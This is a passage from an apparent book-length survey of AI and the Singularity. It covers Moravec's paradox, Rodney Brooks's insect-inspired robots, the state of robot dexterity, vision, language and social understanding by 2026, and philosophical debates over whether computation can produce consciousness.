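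OpenAI's researchers gave mixed reports about that last need. Researchers on the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Researchers on later stages still credited people with all the ideas they named. Infobae also reports complaints that the agents lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that people had to check closely, although one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

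## What roboticists said machines still lacked

The research that AI agents had taken over at OpenAI and Anthropic by 2026 is done on computers. Roboticists build machines that also have to see, move and handle things, and that experience made many of them cautious about predicting dates. Even Moravec, who expected robots to match people by 2040, said in Scientific American's 2008 report that the companies making commercial mobile robots were struggling or had closed. About 10,000 of these robots were at work worldwide, many of them carts that carried materials around factories. Customers rejected robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in corners, rolled over employees' feet or fell down stairs. Moravec thought a robot had to work for at least six months before its first serious problem.

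Brooks gave his students similar warnings. When Aaron Edsinger, who was building a humanoid robot for his doctorate, asked for advice on starting a company, Brooks told him to picture a robot ready for sale as a sheet of graph paper, with his dissertation as one coloured square. The other squares stood for reliability, manufacturing and deployment, according to a profile of Brooks in the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper.

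### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than chess or arithmetic. Researchers encountered it in the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By the time he wrote, two computers at his university ranked among the world's top hundred chess players, but they needed someone to type in the moves, and a robot that found and moved ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

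By his rough estimate, an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. To illustrate the gap in arithmetic, William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits and went wrong after the 527th, while a computer tested in 1989 produced more than a billion digits.

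Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain do both extremely efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They overlook their greater skill at seeing and moving because everyone shares it, and they judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes them. A machine that beats a chess champion therefore looks closer to human-level AI than it is.

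The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that Moravec's paradox describes what AI researchers choose to work on, and can't predict which problems will turn out to be hard. The evolutionary explanation has exceptions. Recognising faces is an ancient skill, but by 2015 programs outscored people on a standard test of matching photographs of faces. The paradox is a poor guide to what machines will learn next, though it is still a good reason not to infer general ability from skill at chess.

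### Robots modelled on insects

Most early mobile robots built a model of their surroundings, planned a route through it and then moved. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, an interview with Edge, Brooks recalled that the robots computed for 15 minutes on a mainframe, moved a couple of feet and started again. Their designers also assumed that nothing around the robots would move in the meantime. One of these robots was Moravec's cart, which needed six hours to cover 20 metres.

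Brooks noticed that insects, with very little brainpower, got around far better than his own robots. After he moved to MIT in 1984, he replaced the central model with layers of simple links between sensors and motors. The lowest layer steered the robot away from anything close. A second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places that looked worth exploring. All the layers ran at once. A higher layer could override the signals in a lower one, but if the higher layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles. Brooks liked to say that the world is its own best model. No part of the system held a complete picture of the room, because the robot could always look again.

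The first of these robots carried a tiny processor. On the day Brooks's group switched it on, it wandered around without hitting anything and avoided the people who walked up to it. Brooks later recounted that both reviewers of his paper on the design recommended rejecting it, but the editor published it in 1986. Three years later he described Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing about a kilogram. It walked over rough ground using 57 small control programs, none of which described the whole walk.

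This work led Brooks to embodiment, the view that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts in the world. Like Moravec, he reasoned from evolution, which took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects and less than half a billion to get from insects to people. Brooks inferred that coping with the physical world was the hard part and that reasoning would be fairly simple to add afterwards. On this view, there is little reason to expect a fast computer and a brain scan to produce a mind.

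### What robots could do in 2008

The most successful robot of the period was the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner made by iRobot, the company Brooks co-founded. In *Robotics*, his slides for a 2008 talk at LAAS, a robotics laboratory in Toulouse, Brooks counted more than three million robots in American homes by December 2007, up from none in the summer of 2002.

Moravec called the Roomba a "simple beast". It moved at random, sensed only the obstacles right next to it and could get trapped in clutter. Brooks admired the Roombas in his laboratory because they came out every night, cleaned, and recharged themselves, and people only had to empty their dirt bins. In *Newsweek*'s interview *Not Quite HAL 9000, But It Vacuums* (Baker, 2008), he said this gave them an "ongoing existence", though a more primitive one than an insect's. He dismissed Honda's walking humanoids as "demo robots" because they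 lacked even this primitive kind of ongoing existence.

Moravec correctly predicted that a vacuum cleaner that mapped the house would do better. Chinese models that used laser sensors eventually displaced the Roomba, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Control layers without a map can usually keep a robot from getting stuck, but they can't keep track of which rooms it has already cleaned.

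Self-driving cars also relied on models of their surroundings. In November 2007, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Urban Challenge on a closed air base in California. The cars had six hours to drive about 60 miles while obeying traffic rules, merging, parking and avoiding human drivers and each other. Eleven cars entered the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon's car won. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and DARPA supplied a digital map of the roads. It took another thirteen years for Waymo, which grew out of a Google project staffed partly by veterans of DARPA's races, to open a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix.

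Laboratory humanoids showed how easily people overestimate a machine. Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head with movable eyes, ears and lips, as Brooks's student at MIT. Kismet scored each part of its camera image for colour, motion and skin tone, and looked towards the highest-scoring part. It lowered the score of anything it had been watching for a while. Three numbers represented its mood and set its facial expression: how aroused it was, how positive or negative its state was, and how open it was to contact. Kismet could recognise tones of voice such as praise or scolding but no words, yet people held conversations with it.

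Brooks had seen the same thing with Cog, a human-sized robot with a head, torso and arms. He told Edge that when Cog turned its eyes and then its head towards a sound, people felt a human presence, though there was very little inside the machine. He told *Newsweek* that such robots could get even sceptics to respond socially for a few seconds, and some people for many minutes. These reactions gave roboticists good reason to distrust impressive demonstrations, including their own.

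In *Robots are narrowing the gap with humans*, Boyd (2009) listed robots that peeled bananas, played the violin and loaded dishwashers. But most of the million or more robots in use around the world worked in factories, repeating a single task.

### The four child-level abilities

In his essay for the 2008 report to which Zorpette and Horgan also contributed, Brooks named four abilities that any true human-level AI would need:

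- the object recognition of a 2-year-old
- the language of a 4-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old
- the social understanding of an 8-year-old

He wrote that building a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100. Faster computers had made many problems easier, but he thought these also needed fundamental breakthroughs, whose timing nobody can predict. His Toulouse slides listed the same four as research still to be done, beside pictures of vision programs that had failed, including one he had written in 1981. The list had grown over time. Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* had earlier reported only two goals, the recognition skills of a toddler and the dexterity of a 6-year-old. Brooks said then that robots had already become "pretty good at navigation".

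Brooks set no pass marks for his test, so people can argue about whether a machine has met it. The test also covers only human-level AI, which is one part of what "Singularity" means. The machine that Good imagined designing other machines would not need hands if people or factories built its designs. If machines lacked only dexterity, progress in software could still speed up sharply while nurses, plumbers and cooks kept their jobs.

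### Why motors did not follow computer chips

Brooks's Toulouse slides assumed that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.45 times a year, a rate he took from data for 1950 to 2000. A robot of the same price would therefore have about 40 times as much computing power after ten years. After twenty the factor is

1.45^20 = about 1,700.

Robot makers got this improvement almost free, because buyers of computers, phones and games paid for its development. Cameras and memory got cheaper in the same way. Brooks knew the danger of extending such trends. He calculated that an iPod whose storage doubled every year would hold 40 petabytes by 2025 for $400, and a later slide, headed "Exponential Reality", showed an S-curve, in which growth eventually levels off. In 2025, $400 bought a disk of roughly 20 terabytes, about 1/2,000 of that amount.

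Physical limits kept motors, gears and hands from improving the way transistors did. A transistor only has to represent a bit, so it works just as well after engineers shrink it. A robot's arm has to lift a plate, and a much smaller motor can't do that. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's estimate that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be to move the things people move, so their price might eventually fall fourfold. In 2008, Moore doubted that machines would match what people do with their fingers.

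Moravec's own plans for a lighter robot contain similar numbers. In 1991 he expected better batteries to cut their share of the weight to about a quarter, stronger magnets to halve the weight of the motors, and composite materials to reduce the weight of the frame to a quarter. Engineers could make each of these large improvements only once, while computing improved by as much every two to four years.

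Prices have fallen further than Brooks's factor of four suggests. Battery packs cost roughly a tenth as much in 2025 as in 2010, largely because of demand from electric cars. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree began selling a walking humanoid for $5,900. Research humanoids had once cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. But Unitree's robot is only about 1.2 metres tall and can carry very little. Brooks's claim holds up better for the machines he limited it to, which do "real work with real payloads".

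He also described a way to get round the problem by replacing expensive mechanical precision with cheap computing. Some of his laboratory's robots had a spring between each motor and the limb it moved. The force in a spring is proportional to how far it stretches, so a computer can measure the stretch to work out how hard the limb is pushing. The springs also absorbed shocks, which made the arms safer around people. A low-cost version gave inaccurate forces, but software running on a $100 computer the size of a stick of gum corrected most of the error. Software cannot, however, make up for a finger or touch sensor that the robot doesn't have.

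### Moravec's reply

Moravec thought robots' bodies were already good enough. In 2008 he cited industrial robots as proof that mechanical arms could do manual work, and blamed robots' remaining shortcomings on weak computers. Personal computers then ran at about 10,000 MIPS, which he estimated was equivalent to the 0.1-gram brain of a guppy. He expected that to be enough for a robot to find its way reliably around unfamiliar buildings, but estimated that matching a human brain would take 10,000 times more computing power.

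In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), Brooks considered the plastic reach-grabber that people use to pick up litter. It has two fingers, one movement and no sense of touch at the tips, but a person using one is more dexterous than any robot hand ever built. If a human brain can do so much with such a bad hand, robots of the time must have lacked good control more than good hardware. This is the best argument for that view, though the comparison isn't perfect, because the person can still feel forces through the handle.

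Moravec also said he would accept that brains had an ability computers lacked if robots still lacked some human or animal skill after their computers became powerful enough to match a whole brain. By his measure, graphics cards had reached that power by 2025, and robots still can't use their hands as well as a 6-year-old can. But it is too early to call his prediction a failure, because the hardware has been affordable for only a few years and he had always expected programs to arrive after the machines that could run them.

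### Recognising objects

Computers became good at naming objects much sooner than at anything else on Brooks's list. In 2012 a neural network cut the error rate on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories of photographs, from about 26 to about 15 percent. By 2015 the best networks made fewer errors than a careful human volunteer, who got about 5 percent wrong. Current systems can name far more things than a 2-year-old, who knows only a few hundred words.

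Brooks objected in 2018 that labelling pictures isn't the same as seeing. He described a vision system for cars that mistook a stop sign for a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign after someone stuck a few pieces of tape on it. A person would have noticed that the sign was red. Recognising colour is hard for a machine because the light an object reflects changes with the lighting. People unconsciously correct for this using shadows and what they know about the object, while a camera records only the light that reaches it.

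Later systems improved a great deal, but unevenly. BabyVision, published in January 2026, is a set of 388 visual puzzles that need little or no language, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the piece that fits a gap. Adults averaged 94 percent, while the best AI model in the first round of tests scored just under 50 percent, below a group of 6-year-olds. That score may not last, since models have improved on other benchmarks within months, but it shows that a system can name almost anything in a photograph and still fail at visual tasks that are easy for a small child.

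### Language

Ordinary sentences depend on unstated knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to know that "it" means the trophy. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58 percent of such sentences right. In 2018 Brooks still cited such problems as evidence of how far machines were from common sense. One of his examples was whether a pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. By 2019 language models could answer about 90 percent of a standard set of such questions.

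In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks accepted that language models had surpassed anything people had expected soon. They had done so without the experience of the physical world that researchers, including Brooks, had expected a machine to need. This is the strongest evidence against embodiment as a theory of all intelligence. Brooks had thought that reasoning and language would be easy to add once a robot could cope with the world, but developers got language first, from systems with no body.

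The models did not learn as children do. A 4-year-old has heard perhaps a few tens of millions of words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Language models also state falsehoods confidently, as Brooks pointed out. But by any reasonable reading they meet his test, which was to match the language ability of a 4-year-old.

### Social understanding

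Psychologists often test children's social understanding with stories about false beliefs. In one, someone puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, another person moves it to a cupboard, and the child has to say where the first person will look. Michal Kosinski of Stanford gave language models 40 such tasks, each with several variations. A model had to answer all the variations correctly to solve a task. In results he published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as 6-year-olds in earlier studies.

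Other researchers doubted that such scores showed real understanding. Tomer Ullman of Harvard found in 2023 that small changes to the story could make an earlier model answer wrongly. If the container was transparent, for instance, the model still predicted that the person would be wrong about what was inside. Newer models handle many of these variations, but published stories about false beliefs are also common in their training text.

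A robot has to judge social situations from what it sees, without a written description. In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University showed people three-second video clips and asked them to judge, for example, whether the people on screen were interacting. They then tested how well more than 350 AI models could predict the answers. People largely agreed with one another, but no model matched their judgements on every type of question. An 8-year-old can understand social situations by watching them as well as by reading about them, so machines have met this part of Brooks's test only for situations described in text.

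### Dexterity

Progress on robot hands has been slowest. In 2018 Brooks compared the gripper on a robot arm he had programmed at Stanford in 1977 with one his company sold in 2017. Both had two parallel fingers that slid together and apart. He wrote that he could pull his keys out of his pocket without looking, but would not let a robot try. He noted that online shops still needed people to pick items off shelves and pack them, despite a strong financial incentive to automate the work.

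Robots have since taken over part of that last job. In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot that senses force on contact. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three-quarters of the types of item in its warehouses, at roughly the speed of its human workers. Figure, which builds humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its robots, working at fixed stations, had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. These are the companies' own figures, and both kinds of robot did a narrow job in a building laid out for it.

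Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson proposed a broader test in 2025. His "humanoid Olympics" has 15 tasks that he thinks any 8-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. That December, Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, trained its robots on some of the tasks, using several hours of demonstrations for each. The company reported that the robots washed a greasy pan, used a key and made a peanut butter sandwich, and that they succeeded in about half of all attempts. The robots had cameras and two-finger grippers instead of humanlike hands, and they could not attempt the dress shirt because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

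Longer chores are harder still. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which Stanford researchers organised, tested programs on 50 household tasks in a detailed simulation. The winner earned 26 percent of the available credit, including credit for partly finished tasks. A 6-year-old might also do badly at some of those chores, but few people would say that robots can handle building bricks as well as a 6-year-old can.

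### Learning dexterity from video

In 2025 Tesla and Figure planned to teach humanoids manual skills mainly by training neural networks on video of people. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts or picked things up. Figure said it could transfer knowledge directly from everyday video to its robots because they see and move much as people do. Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect such methods to let humanoids replace manual workers within decades.

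He began with speech recognition, image labelling and language generation, the three cases in which large-scale learning had worked best. In each case, he argued, engineers had first put the data into a form that suited the task. Speech programs cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks had a structure, inspired by the visual systems of cats and monkeys, that let them recognise a shape wherever it appeared. Language models broke text into a fixed vocabulary of word parts. People have long been able to record sounds, pictures and words and play them back to others, but they have never had a comparable way to record touch.

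People rely heavily on touch to use their hands. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks described two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

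Brooks's account of the three successes is partly out of date. Since about 2020, developers have trained image networks with much less built-in structure, and with enough data these do as well as the earlier networks or better. The match experiment is also mixed evidence. The woman did eventually light a match with numb fingertips, and a robot that had never had a sense of touch could practise thousands of times with other sensors. But Brooks is right that video leaves out force. A film of someone opening a jar shows how the fingers move but not how hard they squeeze.

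Brooks also objected to what the robots learn. Most projects train a policy, a rule that turns current sensor readings into the next movement. He suspected that people instead follow a plan made up of smaller steps, and use touch to adjust it as they go. Some developers already combine the two approaches. Figure's control system, for example, has a slow network that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast one that adjusts the body's movements 200 times a second.

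Large humanoids also pose a danger that videos rarely show. They stay upright by pumping energy into their legs, and if they fall anyway, the legs can hit whatever is nearby. Doubling a robot's size in every direction multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks concluded that its movements take about eight times the energy. The energy of a fall increases even more, by a factor of 16, because the heavier robot also falls twice as far. Brooks advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

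### The developers' answer

Some developers disagreed with Brooks about the goal. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told the Deccan Herald that general-purpose robots don't need human-level dexterity to be worth buying. His company's humanoid, Digit, moves containers in warehouses. Velagapudi's defence of the business is reasonable, but in making it he gives up the claim Brooks was attacking, that one humanoid could do any manual job without changes to the workplace.

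Others are adding touch to robots. In October 2025, two weeks after the essay appeared, Figure presented a new model whose fingertip sensors, it said, could detect a weight of three grams. Sensitive materials had existed for much longer. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Can Ape Us, But Will They Ever Get Real?* described a film made at the University of Nebraska in 2006 that could detect details as small as 40 micrometres, about as well as a human finger. The difficulty has been making such sensors durable and cheap, and then collecting data with them. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. As the wearer handles objects through the robot hand, the system records the movements and what the robot's fingers sense. Brooks praised this as a step beyond video.

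A reader of Brooks's essay used his concession about language to argue against him. Machines had mastered language from text alone, the reader argued, although sceptics had been certain that this was impossible without access to the things that words refer to, so enough video might teach robots dexterity. The reader also pointed out that nothing like the Internet's supply of text exists for dexterity. The problem also differs in kind, because a robot has to turn pictures into forces, while a language model's input and output are both text. Practice can supply some of what the pictures lack. Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that letting robots learn from their own attempts more than doubled the work they completed per hour on some of its hardest tasks.

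For now, some companies rely on people to do what their robots can't. 1X Technologies, of Palo Alto, offered a $20,000 home humanoid for delivery in 2026. Its employees would operate the robot remotely when it met a task it had not learned. Remote operation gives the company training data that includes what the robot's own joints and motors did. It also means that when the robot empties a customer's dishwasher, a person may be controlling it.

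Someone who works on Agility's Digit robot answered Brooks on safety in the comments under his essay. Agility kept its robots physically separate from workers, as factories do with many other industrial machines, and the commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that could safely leave its enclosure. Brooks replied, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not." He had once been standing too close to a Digit when it fell over.

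## Whether computation is enough for a mind

Engineers may eventually give machines better hands and better social judgement. Some doubters thought machines lacked something that no amount of such engineering would supply. They made three claims, which people often ran together:

- Machines will never behave as intelligently as people.
- Machines may behave intelligently, but they will experience nothing. Philosophers call such a being a zombie.
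- Computation is the wrong description of what brains do.

Someone can hold any of these without the others. Zorpette wrote in the 2008 report, to which Horgan also contributed, that the idea of a conscious machine is central to every version of the Singularity, although Good's argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious.

### Brooks's missing ingredient

Brooks had no doubt that people are machines. O'Reilly's *Flesh and Machines*, a critical chapter on Brooks's 2002 book of the same name, quotes him as writing, "I believe myself and my children all to be mere machines." In Salon's interview about the book, *Flesh, robots and God*, he reasoned that if molecules interacting by rules can have emotions and consciousness, then silicon and steel could too. He treated it as a separate question whether people were clever enough to build such a machine, noting that a raccoon has good hands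 but nobody thinks it could build a robot raccoon. He was more doubtful about uploading, because a person's consciousness might be too closely tied to their own brain to be moved in the next three or four hundred years.

He also suspected that scientists were missing something about living things. Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, an essay for *Nature*, pointed out that programs predict the behaviour of fluids, planets and nuclear explosions accurately, while models of living systems never work as well as the real ones. He considered four explanations:

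1. The models have a few parameters wrong.
2. The models are too simple and fall below some threshold of complexity.
3. The computers are too slow.
4. The models leave out something fundamental that nobody has yet imagined.

Brooks thought the first two unlikely, since somebody would probably have stumbled on a much better model by then. He took the third more seriously because of Deep Blue. Kasparov said it seemed to play as though it had a plan, although it only searched through moves as its weaker predecessors had, but faster. Brooks spent most of the essay on the fourth. He wrote that if programmers who didn't quite understand physics left mass out of a simulation of elastic objects, the objects would fall correctly and the mistake would show only when they collided.

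The missing element might be "new stuff" or "new mathematics". The physicist Roger Penrose had proposed that consciousness depends on quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside nerve cells. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested a new basic property of matter. Brooks's working hypothesis needed no new physics. He imagined a society that had never invented computers and found a working one. Its scientists could measure the signals inside, but he strongly suspected they would have to reinvent the idea of computation before they could explain the signals. In *Beyond Computation* (2002), he compared biologists to astronomers who had observations and geometry but not yet calculus.

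In *Review of Flesh and Machines*, Kurzweil (2002) reported that Brooks called the missing ingredient "the juice" without quite explaining what it was. Kurzweil thought researchers already knew some of the principles, such as self-organisation and massive parallelism, and would learn the rest by reverse engineering the brain. Both men expected there to be undiscovered principles, but Kurzweil had a date for their discovery, while Brooks wrote that nobody could foresee whether it would happen at all. In *The Deep Question*, another conversation with Edge, Brooks admitted that the whole idea might be "wishful thinking".

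Brooks's new mathematics, if it exists, would not make artificial minds impossible. Living matter would still obey known physics, so copying a brain without understanding it could still work. The difficulty would be the amount of computing needed. Brooks noted that reproducing the shape of a cell membrane takes a great deal of it, because the shape comes from a continuous balancing of forces between molecules. Brain emulation might then need something like Sandberg and Bostrom's most detailed models, or models that take even more computing.

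Penrose's version would be a bigger obstacle to uploading. In the 2008 report, the neuroscientist Christof Koch explained that if Penrose were right, uploading would require a quantum computer with the capacity of a brain. Koch saw no compelling evidence that brains use quantum effects. Kurzweil added that engineers could build the same effects into machines.

Progress since 2001 in computer vision, the field Brooks knew best, counts against his hypothesis. He suggested that computers might need a new mathematical principle to recognise everyday objects and pick them out from their background. He thought a small fix, such as neural networks with five layers instead of three, was unlikely to be the answer. The network that transformed image recognition in 2012 had eight layers, and one of its successors in 2015 had 152. They learned from far more pictures on much faster chips. Object recognition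 mostly needed larger networks, more data and more computing power, rather than a new principle. Brooks's hypothesis might still be true of other things that living systems do, such as growing and repairing themselves.

### From living matter to metaphor

Brooks later focused more on how scientists describe the brain. In *Computation as the Ultimate Metaphor* (2008), he recalled that writers had compared it to a hydraulic machine, clockwork, a steam engine, a telephone exchange and then a digital computer. He had been waiting for someone to compare it to the World Wide Web, and an audience member in Utah eventually did. Because each generation chose its most advanced technology, he doubted that computation would be the final metaphor.

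Brooks's best example was the orbit of Pluto, which some of his colleagues had managed to describe as a computation that the planet carries out on the forces acting on it. He thought Newton's laws explained the orbit much more simply. He likewise suspected that scientists would find a better account of walking over rough ground than one in which the walker computes the best place for each foot. He continued to use computation to build robots.

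By November 2021 Brooks was blunter, opening his IEEE Spectrum column *Cognition without computation* with the suggestion that human cognition "might have nothing whatsoever to do with computation" (Brooks, 2021). He was still tentative, and in his one-line summary of the column in *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles* he asks whether computation is the right way to think about cognition.

The list of discarded metaphors is weaker evidence than it looks, because a computer can simulate both a steam engine and a telephone exchange, whereas a steam engine can't imitate a telephone exchange. In *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, a New York Times opinion piece, the psychologist Gary Marcus complains that too many scientists have given up on the comparison and put far too little in its place. The Pluto example also implies little about AI. Even if Pluto computes nothing, a computer can predict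 where it will be next year. Similarly, a computer may be able to control a pair of legs even if people don't walk by computing.

### Sharkey and the burden of proof

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, doubted that a computer could have experience. The introduction to his *New Scientist* interview with Nic Fleming, carried in GlobalSpec's *Why AI is a Dangerous Dream* (2009), described him as a former believer in AI. Fleming asked whether anyone was close to building a sentient machine. Sharkey said there was no evidence of even a first step, and that people forget they are assuming the mind is computational. When he pointed this out, believers asked him what else the mind could be, and whether he thought it was supernatural. He answered that it could be "a physical system that cannot be recreated by a computer".

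*Noel Sharkey on AI* (2009), a blog post that quotes this reply in full, calls it the silliest in the interview. The blogger objected that the computational theory rests on evidence, and that Sharkey offered no alternative. The blogger conceded that a simulated rainstorm can't make anyone wet, but argued that a simulated abacus really adds and a simulated chess player really wins. On the same day, another blogger wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2009) that Sharkey's claim "would require some evidence to support it". An anonymous reader of the first blog defended Sharkey, arguing that people may criticise a theory without having a replacement, and that he had said "recreated", not "simulated".

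The reader was right that Sharkey claimed only that the mind *could* be a non-computational system, which he could say without identifying a non-computational ingredient. But that possibility alone is no reason to expect AI to fail. The abacus is a more helpful example because it shows that some things, such as a sum, a chess move or the design of a computer chip, are just as useful when they come from a simulation. Nobody knows whether experience is like these or more like rain, which a simulation can represent but not produce.

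Sharkey also doubted that machines were intelligent in the way animals are. *artificial intelligence gets a reality check* quotes him as saying that the intelligence belonged to the person who wrote the program. That was already hard to maintain in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, since none of its programmers could have. Sharkey also asked why machines without desires would "want" to take over. But a chess program will take its opponent's queen without, as far as anyone knows, any desire to win.

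Sharkey had a stronger case about appearances. He argued that robotics exploits people's tendency to treat machines as animals, as makers of automata had done since Hero of Alexandria (reposted by johannes, 2009, a blogger at the art group monochrom). Brooks had seen this tendency at his own company. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks (2002) describes how Jim Lynch, who designed the electronics of a $100 robot doll, had a prototype on his desk when it began to cry for its bottle. Lynch went to find a bottle, although he could have switched the doll off.

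### Gelernter against Kurzweil

In November 2006, MIT held a debate between Kurzweil and David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist, moderated by Brooks, on whether intelligent machines would be conscious or merely zombies. KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006) contains the transcript.

Gelernter saw no reason why software could not simulate the whole range of human thought, from focused analysis to the loose associations of someone falling asleep, though he thought researchers were going about it the wrong way. He denied only that software would be conscious. By consciousness he meant private mental states with no outward function, such as enjoying a memory without showing it. His argument went roughly like this:

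1. Any program can run on any computer, and a person can also carry out its instructions by hand.
2. A person who does this is aware of following instructions, but no second consciousness comes into being.
3. A computer running the program does nothing logically different.
4. Running a program therefore does not create consciousness.

A brain is different, he said, because nobody can peel the mind off it and run it somewhere else.

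Kurzweil recognised a version of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. He replied that such examples mislead because they make the program seem small. He estimated that a brain performs 10^16 calculations per second. A person doing one calculation a second would take about 320 million years to work through one second of thought. Gelernter admitted that he couldn't be sure what would happen with an enormous program, but he saw no reason to expect consciousness. Kurzweil also appealed to the brain's massive parallelism. Gelernter answered, correctly, that one ordinary PC could do the same work more slowly.

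Kurzweil did better when he applied the argument to the brain. Each neuron only shuffles chemicals, and if shuffling symbols can't produce understanding, it is hard to see why shuffling chemicals should. This exposes the weakness of the second step. A tiny worker who carried chemicals between neurons in somebody's head would not notice that person's mind, even though it existed, so what the worker notices is evidence about the worker's own mind and not about whether there is a second one.

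Gelernter's answer was that the chemicals might matter. He compared consciousness to the blue pigment ultramarine, which for centuries painters could get only by grinding up lapis lazuli, an expensive stone. No law of nature guaranteed another source, but French chemists eventually made a cheap substitute. Gelernter concluded that people who think consciousness can come from something other than a living organism have to show that it can. That is fair, but they would need a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

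Brooks asked Gelernter what would convince him that a digital computer was conscious, and asked Kurzweil what would convince him that digital hardware was not enough. Kurzweil talked about modelling neurons until Brooks told him that he hadn't answered the question. Gelernter said that he knew of no general test. He explained that people assume others have minds because they are similar creatures, and that they assume this even of an unconscious stranger. Kurzweil had already granted that any consciousness detector would rest on philosophical assumptions. He predicted that people would come to believe that machines were conscious, since the machines would be clever and would get angry with anyone who didn't believe them.

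### Koch and Tononi's measure

In *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), the neuroscientists Koch, of Caltech, and Giulio Tononi, of the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to answer Brooks's question. They thought people would eventually build conscious machines, since consciousness is part of the natural world.

Koch and Tononi first argued that a conscious machine would not need every human ability. Dreamers are conscious although they are almost cut off from their surroundings. The patient known as H.M. remained conscious after surgery in 1953 left him unable to form new long-term memories. Other patients lose language, or most of their emotions, and still see and hear. Koch and Tononi concluded that consciousness does not require a body that acts in the world, though they left open whether a child needs one to develop consciousness.

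In their view, consciousness does require integrated information. A photodiode that detects whether a screen is light or dark has two possible states, or one bit of information. A person who sees the dark screen also rules out every other colour, face and scene they could have seen. But having many states is not enough. A one-megapixel camera can record 2^1,000,000 different patterns, but nobody thinks it sees. Its million photodiodes work independently, so cutting the chip into pieces would change nothing. A person can't split an experience this way, for example by seeing the colours without the shapes.

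Tononi's measure, Φ (phi), is the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. It is one bit for the photodiode and zero for the camera chip. The cerebellum has more neurons than the rest of the brain, yet damage to it leaves consciousness intact. The theory's explanation is that the cerebellum's modules hardly interact.

Φ is impractical to calculate for large systems because it requires comparing the possible ways of dividing the system up. There are about 4 × 10^90 ways to split a roundworm's 302 neurons into two groups. Koch and Tononi therefore suggested a practical test in which a machine describes a picture. It should recognize a liquor-store robbery in a frame from the film *Repo Man*, but it should not raise the alarm when a five-year-old walks in with a toy pistol. They wrote that no machine came close to passing.

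AI models in 2026 can describe most such scenes well, though they still fail at some visual puzzles that small children solve. Their success would be some evidence of consciousness under the 2008 test, but hardly any under Koch and Tononi's later account. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, wrote that digital computers "would experience next to nothing", even if they ran faithful simulations of a human brain. Φ depends on how a machine's physical parts affect one another, whatever program is running, and the parts of an ordinary chip are only weakly integrated. Hardware wired like a brain might have a much higher Φ. In the subtitle of his 2019 book, Koch wrote that consciousness "can't be computed".

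This would undermine the hope of living on in a computer. An upload could talk like the original person and remember the same childhood while experiencing almost nothing. The gradual replacement of neurons that Kurzweil described might have the same result if the replacements were ordinary digital chips, though the patient would still say that everything felt normal.

The theory is far from established, however. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson showed that a simple, regular network of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain without doing anything intelligent, which he took as a refutation of the theory. Tononi accepted the result but replied that such a network would be conscious. No experiment can determine whether it would be.

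### Vinge's shrinking islands

In his essay for the 2008 report, Vinge proposed replacing much of the argument about minds with the question of whether any tasks would remain that only people could do. He borrowed Hanson's image of a rising sea, which was similar to one Moravec had used in 1998. In Vinge's version, the tasks that only people can do were once a continent and had become an archipelago by the end of the twentieth century. He guessed that computers would probably be as smart as people, "but only briefly".

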